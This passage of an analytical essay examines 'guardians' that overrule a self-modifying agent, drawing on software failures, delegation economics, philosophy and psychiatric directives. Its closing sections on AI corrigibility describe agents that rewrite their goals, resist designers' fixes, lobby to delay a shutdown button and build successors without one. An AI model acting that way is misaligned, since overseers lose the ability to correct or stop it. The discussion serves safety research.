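Clients that share a guardian may also share its failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers who used its software on Windows. The software runs deep inside the operating system so that it can stop attacks, and the update crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them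 one at a time.

CrowdStrike's review found that the new type of update defined 21 inputs while the software supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch, and several earlier updates of this type worked, because those updates accepted any value for the 21st input. The July update was the first to check for a particular value there, so the earlier successes were no evidence that it would work. Customers had given CrowdStrike's software deep access to their machines so that it could protect them, and that access let the software's mistake crash the machines.

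Using the same guardian as everyone else need not raise a client's risk of a failure, but it can make a failure harder to reverse. Suppose a million people each have a 0.1 percent chance per year that their guardian will fail. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 people suffer one each year, and the other 999,000 can help them. If everyone uses the same guardian and it fails for everyone at once, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that all million suffer together. The expected number of victims is the same, but there may be nobody of sound mind left to reverse the damage. A client who might need rescuing therefore has a selfish reason to want other people to use different guardians.

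Staged updates reduce this danger. The makers can send a change to 1 percent of clients and wait before sending it to the rest, as CrowdStrike began to do after the outage. This catches a computer crash within minutes, but an edit that slowly weakens a person's affections may take years to notice, and few makers would wait that long.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a sudden failure. They modelled firms that rank job applicants and proved that all the firms can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the judgement each firm used before.

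For example, suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A firm's own interviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. An algorithm ranks her first 55 percent of the time, second 26 percent and last 19 percent. If the firms use separate interviewers who err independently, one of the firms hires her in 82.5 percent of cases. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 81 percent, because when the first firm misses her, the second relies on the same ranking instead of a new assessment. Neither firm would gain by switching back to its interviewer if the other kept using the algorithm.

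People don't compete for edits as firms compete for applicants, so the result doesn't transfer directly to guardians, but a fresh opinion is still valuable. If a guardian wrongly refuses someone, appealing to another helps only if the other works differently. But a choice of guardians also helps a later self that is looking for permission. If ten guardians each wrongly approve a harmful edit 10 percent of the time, independently, a person who may ask all ten has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

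### A vote among copies

ShardPhoenix also proposed an alternative to a guardian. A person who exists as software could make many copies of themselves, and a majority or two thirds of the copies could vote to rescue any copy that made an error it couldn't recover from alone. Miller liked the idea, but said that in Wright's world the copies would become free individuals who could modify themselves, and the original would have to support them financially until they became adults.

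Voting is attractive because a majority can err less often than a single voter. If three voters each err independently with probability p, the majority errs with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 10 percent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But if the voters are identical copies with the same information, they all give the same answer, and the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time however many there are.

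Copies that aren't identical can also have this problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs can fail together even when they don't influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90 percent of questions are easy and 10 percent are hard, and that each copy gets 2 percent of the easy ones and 82 percent of the hard ones wrong. Each copy still errs on 10 percent of questions overall. The table assumes that on any one question these copies err independently.

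| Voters | One voter | Three voters | Five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard, errors independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Some questions hard | 10% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Identical copies | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Voting among copies almost eliminates errors on the easy questions. On the hard ones, most copies are wrong, so adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely, and five voters do slightly worse than three. A person who misunderstands what they need from other people will probably make copies who misunderstand it too.

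ShardPhoenix's proposal is much better suited to accidents that happen to one copy. If a drug or a bad edit damages only one copy, the others can see the damage and outvote the damaged copy. They still have the judgement it has lost, which is what Miller wanted for a temporary lapse. The protection weakens if the same offer tempts all the copies, or if the others accept the damaged copy's change because that copy seems happy.

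The number of votes required for a rescue also affects how often the copies make mistakes. Suppose each of three copies has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others. If a rescue needs all three votes, the copies will wrongly rescue a healthy copy 0.1 percent of the time, but fail to rescue a damaged one 27 percent of the time. With a simple majority, each mistake happens 2.8 percent of the time. An agent that fears an irreversible edit more than an unnecessary rescue would prefer a simple majority.

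### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tested whether people who write programs separately make mistakes independently. In "N-version programming", several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

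Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, when independent failures would have produced about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, including programs from different universities. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a lack of understanding of geometry.

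Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that a vote among three programs chosen at random would have been wrong on about 37 tests in a million, if a vote counts as wrong whenever at least two of the three fail. An average program working alone was wrong on about 702 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on only about one in a million. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied a single problem, and that their result showed only that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

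In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents, giving them the same specification. As The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, agents from five companies wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more Pascal programs failed together 426 times. By the blog's calculation, independent failures would have produced 6. For Python there were 424 joint failures compared with an expected 57, and for Rust 424 compared with 6. Guardians from different companies, or in different programming languages, may therefore share more mistakes than their separate origins suggest.

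People also can't easily tell from a clean record whether their guardians fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run them for a hundred years and most likely never see a joint failure.

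## A guardian whose judgement differs from one's own

Miller's second reason for appointing a guardian was that it might impose different restrictions from the ones the person would choose alone. This makes sense if the person expects the guardian's choices to be better but can't say in advance what they will be. A person who could say would be able to write those restrictions without a guardian. Whether the guardian's choices will be better depends on why its judgement differs from the person's.

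### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose Clara appoints a guardian. Some years later her brother dies, she asks for an edit that removes grief, and the guardian refuses. They might disagree for any of these reasons:

- The guardian has better information. It knows forty people who bought the edit, and ten of them stopped seeing their friends.
- The guardian is more competent. Clara has read the same reports but misunderstood the statistics.
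- The guardian has different values. Both expect the edit to work, but the guardian thinks that people ought to grieve.
- The guardian is further from the temptation. It knows what Clara knows and wants what she normally wants, but it hasn't just lost a brother.

When Clara appoints a guardian, she should want one that knows more and reasons better than she does, because both make its decisions better by her own standards. She should usually avoid one with different values, since it would use its knowledge and skill for aims she doesn't share. She mainly needs the guardian to be distant from the temptation, but that distance can also mislead it. Someone who isn't grieving may underestimate how bad grief is, and Clara knows something about grief that the guardian doesn't.

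Clara can't tell from a refusal alone which of these she is facing. If the guardian has better information, she should agree once it tells her what it knows. If it reasons better, an explanation should at least reduce the disagreement. If grief is distorting her judgement, she should agree with the guardian when the grief has eased. A disagreement about values can remain after all of this. Clara therefore has good reason to require her guardian to explain its refusals and to let her apply again after a few months. Neither requirement protects her completely, because a guardian that simply disapproves of the edit can claim to know more than it does.

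People sometimes seek out a guardian with better values than their own. A man with a violent temper, for example, might choose a patient friend. But he already wishes he were more patient, so he and his friend hold the same standard and differ only in how they behave.

### What a bias costs

The squared-loss model can quantify the loss from a difference in values. Suppose the guardian chooses s + b + e, where s is the right dose, b is the guardian's bias, and e is a reading error that averages zero. The expected loss is then b² plus the variance of e. If that variance is 1, the guardian's expected loss is b² + 1, compared with 4 for the fixed rule, so the rule is better once b exceeds √3, or about 1.73.

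A guardian with a bias of 2 loses 5, which is more than the rule loses but much less than the 9 that an unrestrained later self with a bias of 3 loses. An agent should also accept more bias in a guardian when the right dose varies more. If the variance of the right dose were 16 instead of 4, the guardian would do better than the rule as long as its bias was below 3.87.

A known, constant bias is easy to correct as long as the guardian doesn't respond to the correction. If the guardian always prescribes 1 unit too much, the appointing self can leave an instruction to subtract 1. But a guardian that finds out about the instruction can prescribe 2 units too much to cancel it. The correction also fails if the appointing self doesn't know the direction of the bias, or if the guardian only says yes or no.

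### Better informed but biased

Someone who has found a knowledgeable but biased guardian could let it decide, or could ask for its advice and keep the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that letting the better-informed party decide is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with one's own uncertainty.

Advice does worse because a biased adviser has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the guardian knows s exactly and has a bias of 1. If it decides, the expected loss is 1. If it only advises, it will overstate the dose, the appointing self will discount what it says, and the guardian will respond by overstating further. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such an adviser can credibly report. If s is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3.46 and 3.46, the guardian can credibly report only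 whether s is above or below −2. The appointing self then picks the average dose for the reported range and has an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from letting the guardian decide.

Once the bias passes 1.73 (the same figure as above, by coincidence), the guardian can't credibly report anything, so asking it is no better than following the fixed rule. Letting it decide is still better than the rule until its bias reaches 2. Advice protects an agent even less if it goes to the tempted later self, who may understand it perfectly and ignore it.

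Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the better-informed party usually makes things worse, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A guardian that expects a veto has reason to propose what will be accepted instead of what it thinks best, so less of its knowledge goes into the decision. A self-modifying agent has another reason not to keep a veto, since its later self would be the one using it.

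When the question is whether to allow something, it may not matter whether the guardian advises or decides. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found that taking advice on a project gives the same result as handing over the decision, if the adviser's bias is small and the person deciding has no information of their own. The adviser can only recommend accepting or rejecting the project, and the other person does best to follow either recommendation. A sensible agent might therefore need only an adviser for a single edit, but the agent needs a guardian because it may not be sensible when it has to decide.

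### The ally principle and its exceptions

In political science, the ally principle is that people delegate to whoever most nearly shares their goals. It follows from the standard model of delegation, in which the delegate already knows the state of the world. If the delegate's goals are closer to those of the principal (the person who delegates), the principal can allow more freedom and lose less by it. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined how far results about delegation depend on the usual assumptions, and found that surprisingly few depend on people's dislike of risk.

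The principle applies to candidates who are equally good at the job. Suppose Clara can choose between a friend with no bias and an error variance of 3, and a specialist with a bias of 1 and an error variance of 0.5. The friend's expected loss is 3 and the specialist's is 1.5, so Clara should choose the specialist even though the friend is the closer ally.

Exceptions also arise among equally able candidates. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) considers a delegate that has to work to learn the state and may fail. The delegate has less reason to try if it can choose the average whenever it has learned nothing. The principal can encourage effort by forbidding the choices around the one the delegate would make in ignorance, so that if it fails to learn the state, it has to choose something it dislikes.

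This penalty hurts the principal too, but a slight bias in the guardian reduces the harm. Suppose Clara forbids every dose within 1 unit of the one her guardian would give without investigating. An unbiased guardian that learns nothing must then miss the average dose by 1 unit, which adds 1 to her expected loss. A guardian with a bias of 0.1 would have given 0.1 without investigating, so Clara forbids the doses between −0.9 and 1.1. If it learns nothing, it dislikes both ends of the gap equally, and Clara can get it to choose −0.9 by also forbidding doses just above 1.1. That adds only 0.81 to her loss, which is 0.19 less than with the unbiased guardian. If the guardian does learn the state, its bias adds 0.01 to her loss. The slightly biased guardian is better unless guardians learn the state at least 95 percent of the time. Ball and Gao proved that a principal prefers a small bias to none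 for a range of assumptions about how hard it is to learn the state.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) identifies another exception. When there are finitely many possible states and the delegate's bias is moderate, a slightly more biased delegate can be the better choice. As the number of states grows, the best restrictions on the delegate approach those of the standard model. None of these exceptions favors a guardian whose values are very different from one's own.

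### How much to hand over

A guardian's bias matters more when its powers are broad. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied when people should let an AI system decide for them. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning the system's beliefs and values would lead that person to agree with its preferences. Someone who hands over only one kind of decision can accept much more misalignment if the system knows enough.

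In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability. Alice cares about her average winnings, which would be −$12.50 if she opened it, so she leaves it shut. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box before deciding for her. He values gains and losses by their square roots, so losing $400 counts as −20 and winning $225 as 15. This makes him too willing, by Alice's standards, to risk the large loss. Even so, his decisions earn her $22.92 on average, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values. She should hire him for any fee below $22.92.

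Herrmann and colleagues still recommend that Alice hire Bob when the fee is $50, but their calculation is flawed. Their scoring method counts avoided losses in Bob's favour, even though the fee itself has enlarged those losses. Hiring him at that fee would leave Alice $27.08 worse off on average than leaving the box shut.

They also consider a delegate's reach, meaning the problems and options it has access to. A guardian might be able to persuade a clinic to reverse an edit when the patient could not, but greater reach can also lead a delegate into worse situations than the person would have faced alone. Someone unsure of a guardian's values could therefore limit it to decisions where its knowledge is most useful, such as reviewing edits to memory, and give it no say over friendships or work.

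### Leaning against the temptation

So far a bias in the guardian's choices has only increased the expected loss, but it can reduce the loss when the guardian shares control with a biased later self. Suppose the final dose is three quarters of what the guardian chooses plus one quarter of what the later self asks for. The later self's bias of 3 then raises the dose by 0.75. A guardian with a bias of −1 lowers it by 0.75, and the two cancel. If the guardian's error variance is 1, the expected loss falls from 1.13 with an unbiased guardian to 0.56 with this one.

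The best opposite bias depends on how much control the guardian has. A guardian with half the control should have a bias of −3, while one with nine tenths needs only −0.33. If the guardian has complete control, any bias does harm. A later self that understands the arrangement can also defeat it. If it asks for 15 units more than the right dose, the final dose is 3 units too high, which is what it wanted.

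The best-known argument for choosing a guardian with different priorities comes from central banking. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Workers and employers agree on wages before they know the inflation rate. The central bank is then tempted to create more inflation than expected, which makes labour cheaper and raises employment. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

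A simplified version of the model shows how a stricter banker helps. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and ε an unforeseen supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, with a variance of 1. Employment differs from its normal level by y = π − πᵉ + ε. Taxes, for example, keep normal employment too low, so society would like y to be 1. Its loss is (y − 1)² + π². The banker minimises (y − 1)² + Xπ², where a larger X means a stronger dislike of inflation. Inflation is then 1/X − ε/(1 + X).

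| Central banker | Average inflation | Variance of employment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's aims (X = 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Dislikes inflation more (X = 3.2) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Shares society's aims and can bind himself in advance | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The stricter banker lowers average inflation but does less to protect jobs when a shock hits, which Rogoff identified as the drawback of the appointment. He proved that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so a banker who cares only about inflation does worse than a moderately strict one.

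The best outcome in the table comes from a banker who shares society's aims and can keep a promise. Rogoff's banker needs an unusual dislike of inflation because he faces the same temptation as anyone else in the job. A guardian that is far removed from the temptation doesn't need a bias to resist it. An agent should therefore look first for a guardian of that kind, and choose a stricter one only if it can't find one that is removed enough.

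Economists later proposed giving the central banker an inflation target or a contract that penalises inflation. In the simplified model, a suitable penalty removes the average inflation without weakening the response to shocks. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, defended appointing a strict banker even when governments can use these methods. The temptation to inflate varies with anything workers learn about a coming shock before they agree on wages. If the government's other methods can't remove all of that variation, a strict banker is still worth appointing.

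### Whose judgement should count

All these calculations measure loss by what the appointing self would want, a standard the later self may reject. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

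Suppose that he does change his mind in middle age. Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, but Parfit thought the wife could plausibly believe that her husband could not release her. She made the promise to the young man, and she may feel that she would betray him by giving in to the older one. In Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, which comes in degrees. The weaker the connection between the two men, the more natural it is to treat them as different people.

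But the older man can use this argument too. If he is a different person, the young man had no obvious right to give away the older man's property. If he is the same person, he can release his wife from her promise. The young man must be connected enough to his later self to have authority over him, but not so connected that the later self can take that authority back.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in *Future Self Paternalism*. People usually justify overriding someone's choices by saying that the person is ignorant or irrational, but they can expect their own later selves to be just as rational and better informed. One of Hanson's examples is Robert Fogel, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Fogel turned down a well-paid job in his father's meat-packing business to work for a left-wing youth organisation. His father suggested that he take the job and use the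 extra money to hire several activists, but Fogel expected he would give less each year until he gave nothing. Another example is Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity in poor countries.

Ord replied that he was mainly guarding against a change in his preferences, not his beliefs. He didn't think his present beliefs were more likely to be true than his later ones, but he thought his later self might want something less moral. He also admitted that the two are hard to separate, since people are biased towards moral beliefs that suit them. His pledge allowed him to break it for a good reason. If he needed a year's salary to save his life, he would spend it on that, partly because he could do more good if he lived.

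Parfit's Russian gives his wife no such discretion, and much of her judgement therefore goes unused. She could tell whether he wanted the land back to pay for a house in Paris or because he had discovered that a moneylender would take it from the peasants within a year. She might refuse in the first case and agree to a better plan in the second, but the promise requires her to refuse in both.

### Taking sides

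In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump to seal the wound. Ahab understands exactly what will happen if they don't seal it, but he begs them to stop. Afterwards, he shows no sign of resenting what they did.

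Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors. Then he began to doubt that gratitude proved anything. He might also be grateful to someone who saved his life by hurting another person, and his gratitude wouldn't show that the act was right. He also noticed that he could choose the hot iron bravely because he wasn't the one about to be burned. He concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, and that he was simply siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

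Schelling thought that both of a person's conflicting selves might be real, though many people assume that only one is and that the guardian has to identify it. He described a patient who pleads every night to die and is relieved every morning that nobody listened. The night self may be exaggerating, or the day self may have a short memory. If both are authentic, the guardian has to decide what is fair between two parties with opposite needs, and knowing more about the patient won't necessarily settle that.

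He saw a gap in the law. People can bind themselves to others by contract but can't make a legally binding promise to themselves. A clinic for people who want to lose weight can't hold a client who asks to leave, even if the client signed up precisely so that it would. Schelling considered letting people submit to a legal guardian who could control their bank account and car keys or confine them without their consent. He listed several dangers:

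- The wrong self may act first and protect its own power to drink or to beat the children.
- A person may have good reason to change their mind. Someone who has sworn off smoking may learn that they are dying of something else.
- An emergency may arise that nobody foresaw.
- Employers, judges or spouses may pressure people into restrictions that are voluntary only in name.

He recommended cautious experiments and expected the law to take years or generations to settle on a sensible approach.

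American courts usually enforce contracts even when people regret them, but Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, wrote that some had made an exception for matters such as parenthood. In one Massachusetts case, a couple undergoing fertility treatment signed forms saying that the wife should have any frozen embryos if they separated. When they divorced, the husband objected. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it wouldn't have enforced one that made a person a parent against his will. Matsumura argued that such courts have no principled reason to favour the later self, since both of the husband's decisions were about whether to have children and were equally central to who he was. But he was writing about promises to other people, such as the wife, who had relied on the forms. If a person binds only himself, he may not let anyone down by changing his mind.

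A guardian could ask whether the appointing self would have changed its mind if it had known what the later self knows. This test works well in many of the cases, including that of the Russian who learns about the moneylender. The smoker who learns that he is dying would have made an exception for that, but a craving gives him no information that his earlier self lacked. The test fails when the later self has learned something that it can't convey. Schelling imagined a person who makes a friend promise to let him die in certain terrible circumstances. He then pleads to live, saying that his earlier self couldn't have known what he knows now, and the friend can't tell whether he has learned something or is just terrified.

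When the guardian is unsure, it can compare the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose delaying an edit for a year does 1 unit of harm if the later self has really learned something, and allowing the edit does 20 units if the later self has only lapsed. The guardian should delay unless it is more than 95 percent sure that the later self has learned something. If the person has only a few months to live, delay is as final as permission, so the threshold would be much lower. This calculation needs a common scale for the two harms, and Schelling doubted that anyone had one.

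### Patients who consent in advance to being overruled

The closest real example of appointing others to overrule oneself is the self-binding directive in psychiatry, in which patients agree while well to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. People with bipolar disorder have a particular reason to want one, because during a manic episode they may feel wonderful, spend their savings, wreck a marriage and see no need for a doctor. Many recover between episodes, so unlike most patients with a living will, they can look back at what happened and revise the directive.

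Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental health care replaced the original provisions in 2020. A patient aged 16 or over who can judge their own interests writes the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It sets out when compulsory care should begin, what form it may take and how long it may last. A judge has to authorise the treatment, so people who can see the present situation decide whether the restriction the patient wrote in advance applies.

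Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed an internet survey of people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 463 (82 percent) supported self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were opposed. Among the supporters, 89 percent said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Opponents worried about practical problems and human rights, and some said their thinking when unwell was valid.

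This strongly supports Miller's exception for temporary lapses, because it comes from people who have experienced both states. But a survey of volunteers may attract those with strong opinions. People in the middle of a severe episode are also unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, so the result mostly reflects the views of the appointing selves. People who have been treated by force also don't always approve of it later. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) followed patients whom English hospitals had admitted against their will, and a year later only about 40 percent thought the admission had been justified. Those patients hadn't agreed to it in advance, and the figure might be higher among people who had.

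Matthé Scholten and colleagues (2023) compared research on the views of patients, professionals and others in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. People hoped that directives would allow earlier treatment and shorter hospital stays, and give patients more control over their care. Most of their worries were practical. Staff might not be able to find the document in a crisis, disagree about what it meant, or struggle to judge whether the patient still had the capacity to decide. Patients might be pressured to sign, as Schelling had feared, or feel let down if staff ignored their directives. Few people raised the philosophical objection that an earlier self has no right to bind a later one.

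A French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary psychiatric advance directives among 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder. Trained workers who had experienced mental illness helped one group write directives. Over the following year, 27 percent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of those who received usual care. Planning ahead may therefore reduce the need for force. Neither the trial, the survey nor the comparison of the three countries tested whether patients do better when a directive overrides their refusal.

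### The cost of reliable help

Even a guardian that makes excellent decisions can weaken the person it protects. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes two ways a strong helper can harm a weaker person. The help may be so thorough that the person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or the person may consider the help so reliable that they stop using their own strength. Yudkowsky compares the second problem to giving a child a trust fund of a hundred million dollars. The child still has plenty to do, but some children in that position never find enough reason to do it.

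He illustrated the first with an AI that wants someone to earn at least $1,000,000, predicts that they will earn $999,750 without help, and gives them the other $250. On one view, the person did 99.975 percent of the work. On another, the AI would have made up any shortfall, so the person would have ended up with the million however little they did. A guardian that corrects every bad edit puts its client in a similar position. The client still chooses, but its life will be much the same whether or not it chooses carefully.

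The helper can't easily solve this by pretending to be unreliable. Yudkowsky observed that such pretence hadn't worked well for the American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he thought that people want to actually steer their own lives, and that a helper should respect this.

A client can cancel the guardian's protection by checking less carefully herself. Suppose Clara, when she is careful, catches 90 percent of harmful edits, and her guardian independently catches 90 percent of those she misses. Out of 100 harmful edits, 1 gets through. If she relaxes and catches half, 5 get through. If she stops checking, 10 get through, as many as if she were careful and had no guardian. She has also lost the habit of checking, so if the guardian ever fails, all 100 will get through.

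Yudkowsky preferred to help people through a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use for their own purposes. A guardian that has to judge unforeseen situations can't be that predictable, though it can be more predictable if it follows its own precedents. If it also lets Clara decide on small edits that are easy to undo, she can make her own mistakes and learn to recognise a bad offer.

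## Whether a guardian can hold an agent that keeps changing

A guardian protects its client only if the guardian still has its power when the client asks for a bad edit to itself. By then the client may have changed many times and may want to get rid of the guardian. One reader of the 2008 discussion believed that anyone could cancel a Werewolf Contract at will. This objection holds unless the later self can't cancel the contract or doesn't want to.

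### Contracts that are slow to cancel

A contract can outlast a lapse without being permanent. Suppose cancelling takes thirty days' notice and the client can withdraw the notice at any time. If lapses last three days on average and have the same chance of ending each day, fewer than 1 in 100,000 will outlast the notice period. If they last ten days on average, about 4 percent will.

A client who has changed his mind for good waits out the month. This is an advantage if he has learned something, but it also means a notice period gives no protection against an edit to his goals, because the new goals will still be there when the month ends.

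Protection against lasting changes also requires that nobody release the guardian on the later self's word alone, that the later self be unable to get the same edit elsewhere, and that the guardian remain willing to refuse. If a software agent can rewrite whatever enforces its contract, it can in effect still cancel it.

### How an agent judges its own future

An agent that wants to keep its guardian is safer than one that merely can't remove it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to leave its own goals alone. At each step, the agent in the paper's model acts on the world and chooses the goal or decision procedure it will use next. It tries to maximise its total score over time, with each step counting for a fraction γ of the one before.

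The result depends on how the agent calculates that total. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it changes itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its present goal, but correctly predicts that it will act differently if it changes itself.

A hypothetical chess program scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and it wins 60 percent of its games. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the weights of all its games add up to 10. The program learns that it can replace its goal with one that always scores 1. If it did so, it would still play the current game properly, but afterwards it would move carelessly and never win again.

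| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds generally. A hedonistic agent can act optimally by replacing its goal with one that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every decision procedure it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goal. It can still make harmless changes, such as computing the same moves faster. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal way of acting involves no self-modification, but this is also true of the ignorant agent, which has no reason to prefer acting that way.

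The theorem assumes perfect rationality, meaning that the agent always finds the best course of action and knows exactly what each change to itself will do. Under that assumption, it seems to imply that a realistic agent doesn't need a guardian for its goals. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing the assumption about self-knowledge as an important next step. Someone considering an edit for grief doesn't know exactly what it will do, and a realistic agent that knows it has similar gaps in its knowledge has good reason to want a guardian against accidental changes.

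The same reasoning works against the guardian once the agent's goals have changed. If an accident leaves a realistic agent wanting staples instead of paperclips, it will judge its guardian by the number of staples it expects to have. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to fix a goal they wrote incorrectly. If they designed it to learn its goal gradually, it may want to change itself so that it stops learning. A realistic agent defends its current goal, so a guardian that relies on its client's cooperation must stop a bad change before it happens.

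*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that if an agent treats its goal as settled, a human's power to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever the goal is.

### Agents that accept correction

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction by the people responsible for it. They considered an agent with a shutdown button. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, lists their five requirements:

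- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they examined didn't meet the requirement that an agent pass on its shutdown button to any agents it builds, because an agent that is indifferent to its own button has no reason to give its successors one.

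Holtman illustrates the problem with an agent that runs a car factory. It can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars at each step. A petrol car scores 2 points until people decide to stop petrol production and press a button, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always scores 1. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby the public to press the button later. Lobbying lowers its score by 2 points, but each step of delay adds 10. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect.

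The agent stops lobbying if electric cars score 2 points each after the press, because it then earns 20 points a step either way. In the simulations, it still lobbied for delay at 1.5 points and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. Companies face a similar problem when they promise executives a payment if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Executives fight a good takeover if the payment is too small and welcome a bad one if it is too large.

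Designers can rarely work out the exact compensation beforehand, and if people set it when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about the amount. Stuart Armstrong's solution was to have the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed. In its basic form, the compensation is the score the agent would have expected without the press minus the score it expects after it.

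Holtman developed this into a safety layer for any agent that maximises a score. The layer becomes part of what the agent maximises, so a realistic agent's tendency to defend its goal also leads it to protect key parts of the layer. He proved that his agents satisfy all five requirements in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where nothing is strong enough to break the safety features. He also mentions a later paper of his in which an agent meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like.

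A corrigible agent has no reason to fight its guardian, but it will accept the guardian's bad corrections as readily as the good ones.

### Deferring because one may be wrong

An agent might also welcome correction because it isn't sure what it should want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot is uncertain about what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence. The paper shows that such a robot has an incentive to leave the switch working, as long as the human isn't too irrational.

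Suppose that an edit is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. An agent that makes the edit without asking gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If it defers to an overseer who is always right, it makes the edit only when the edit is good, and gets 6. If the overseer errs at a rate e, forbidding good edits and permitting bad ones equally often, the agent gets

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

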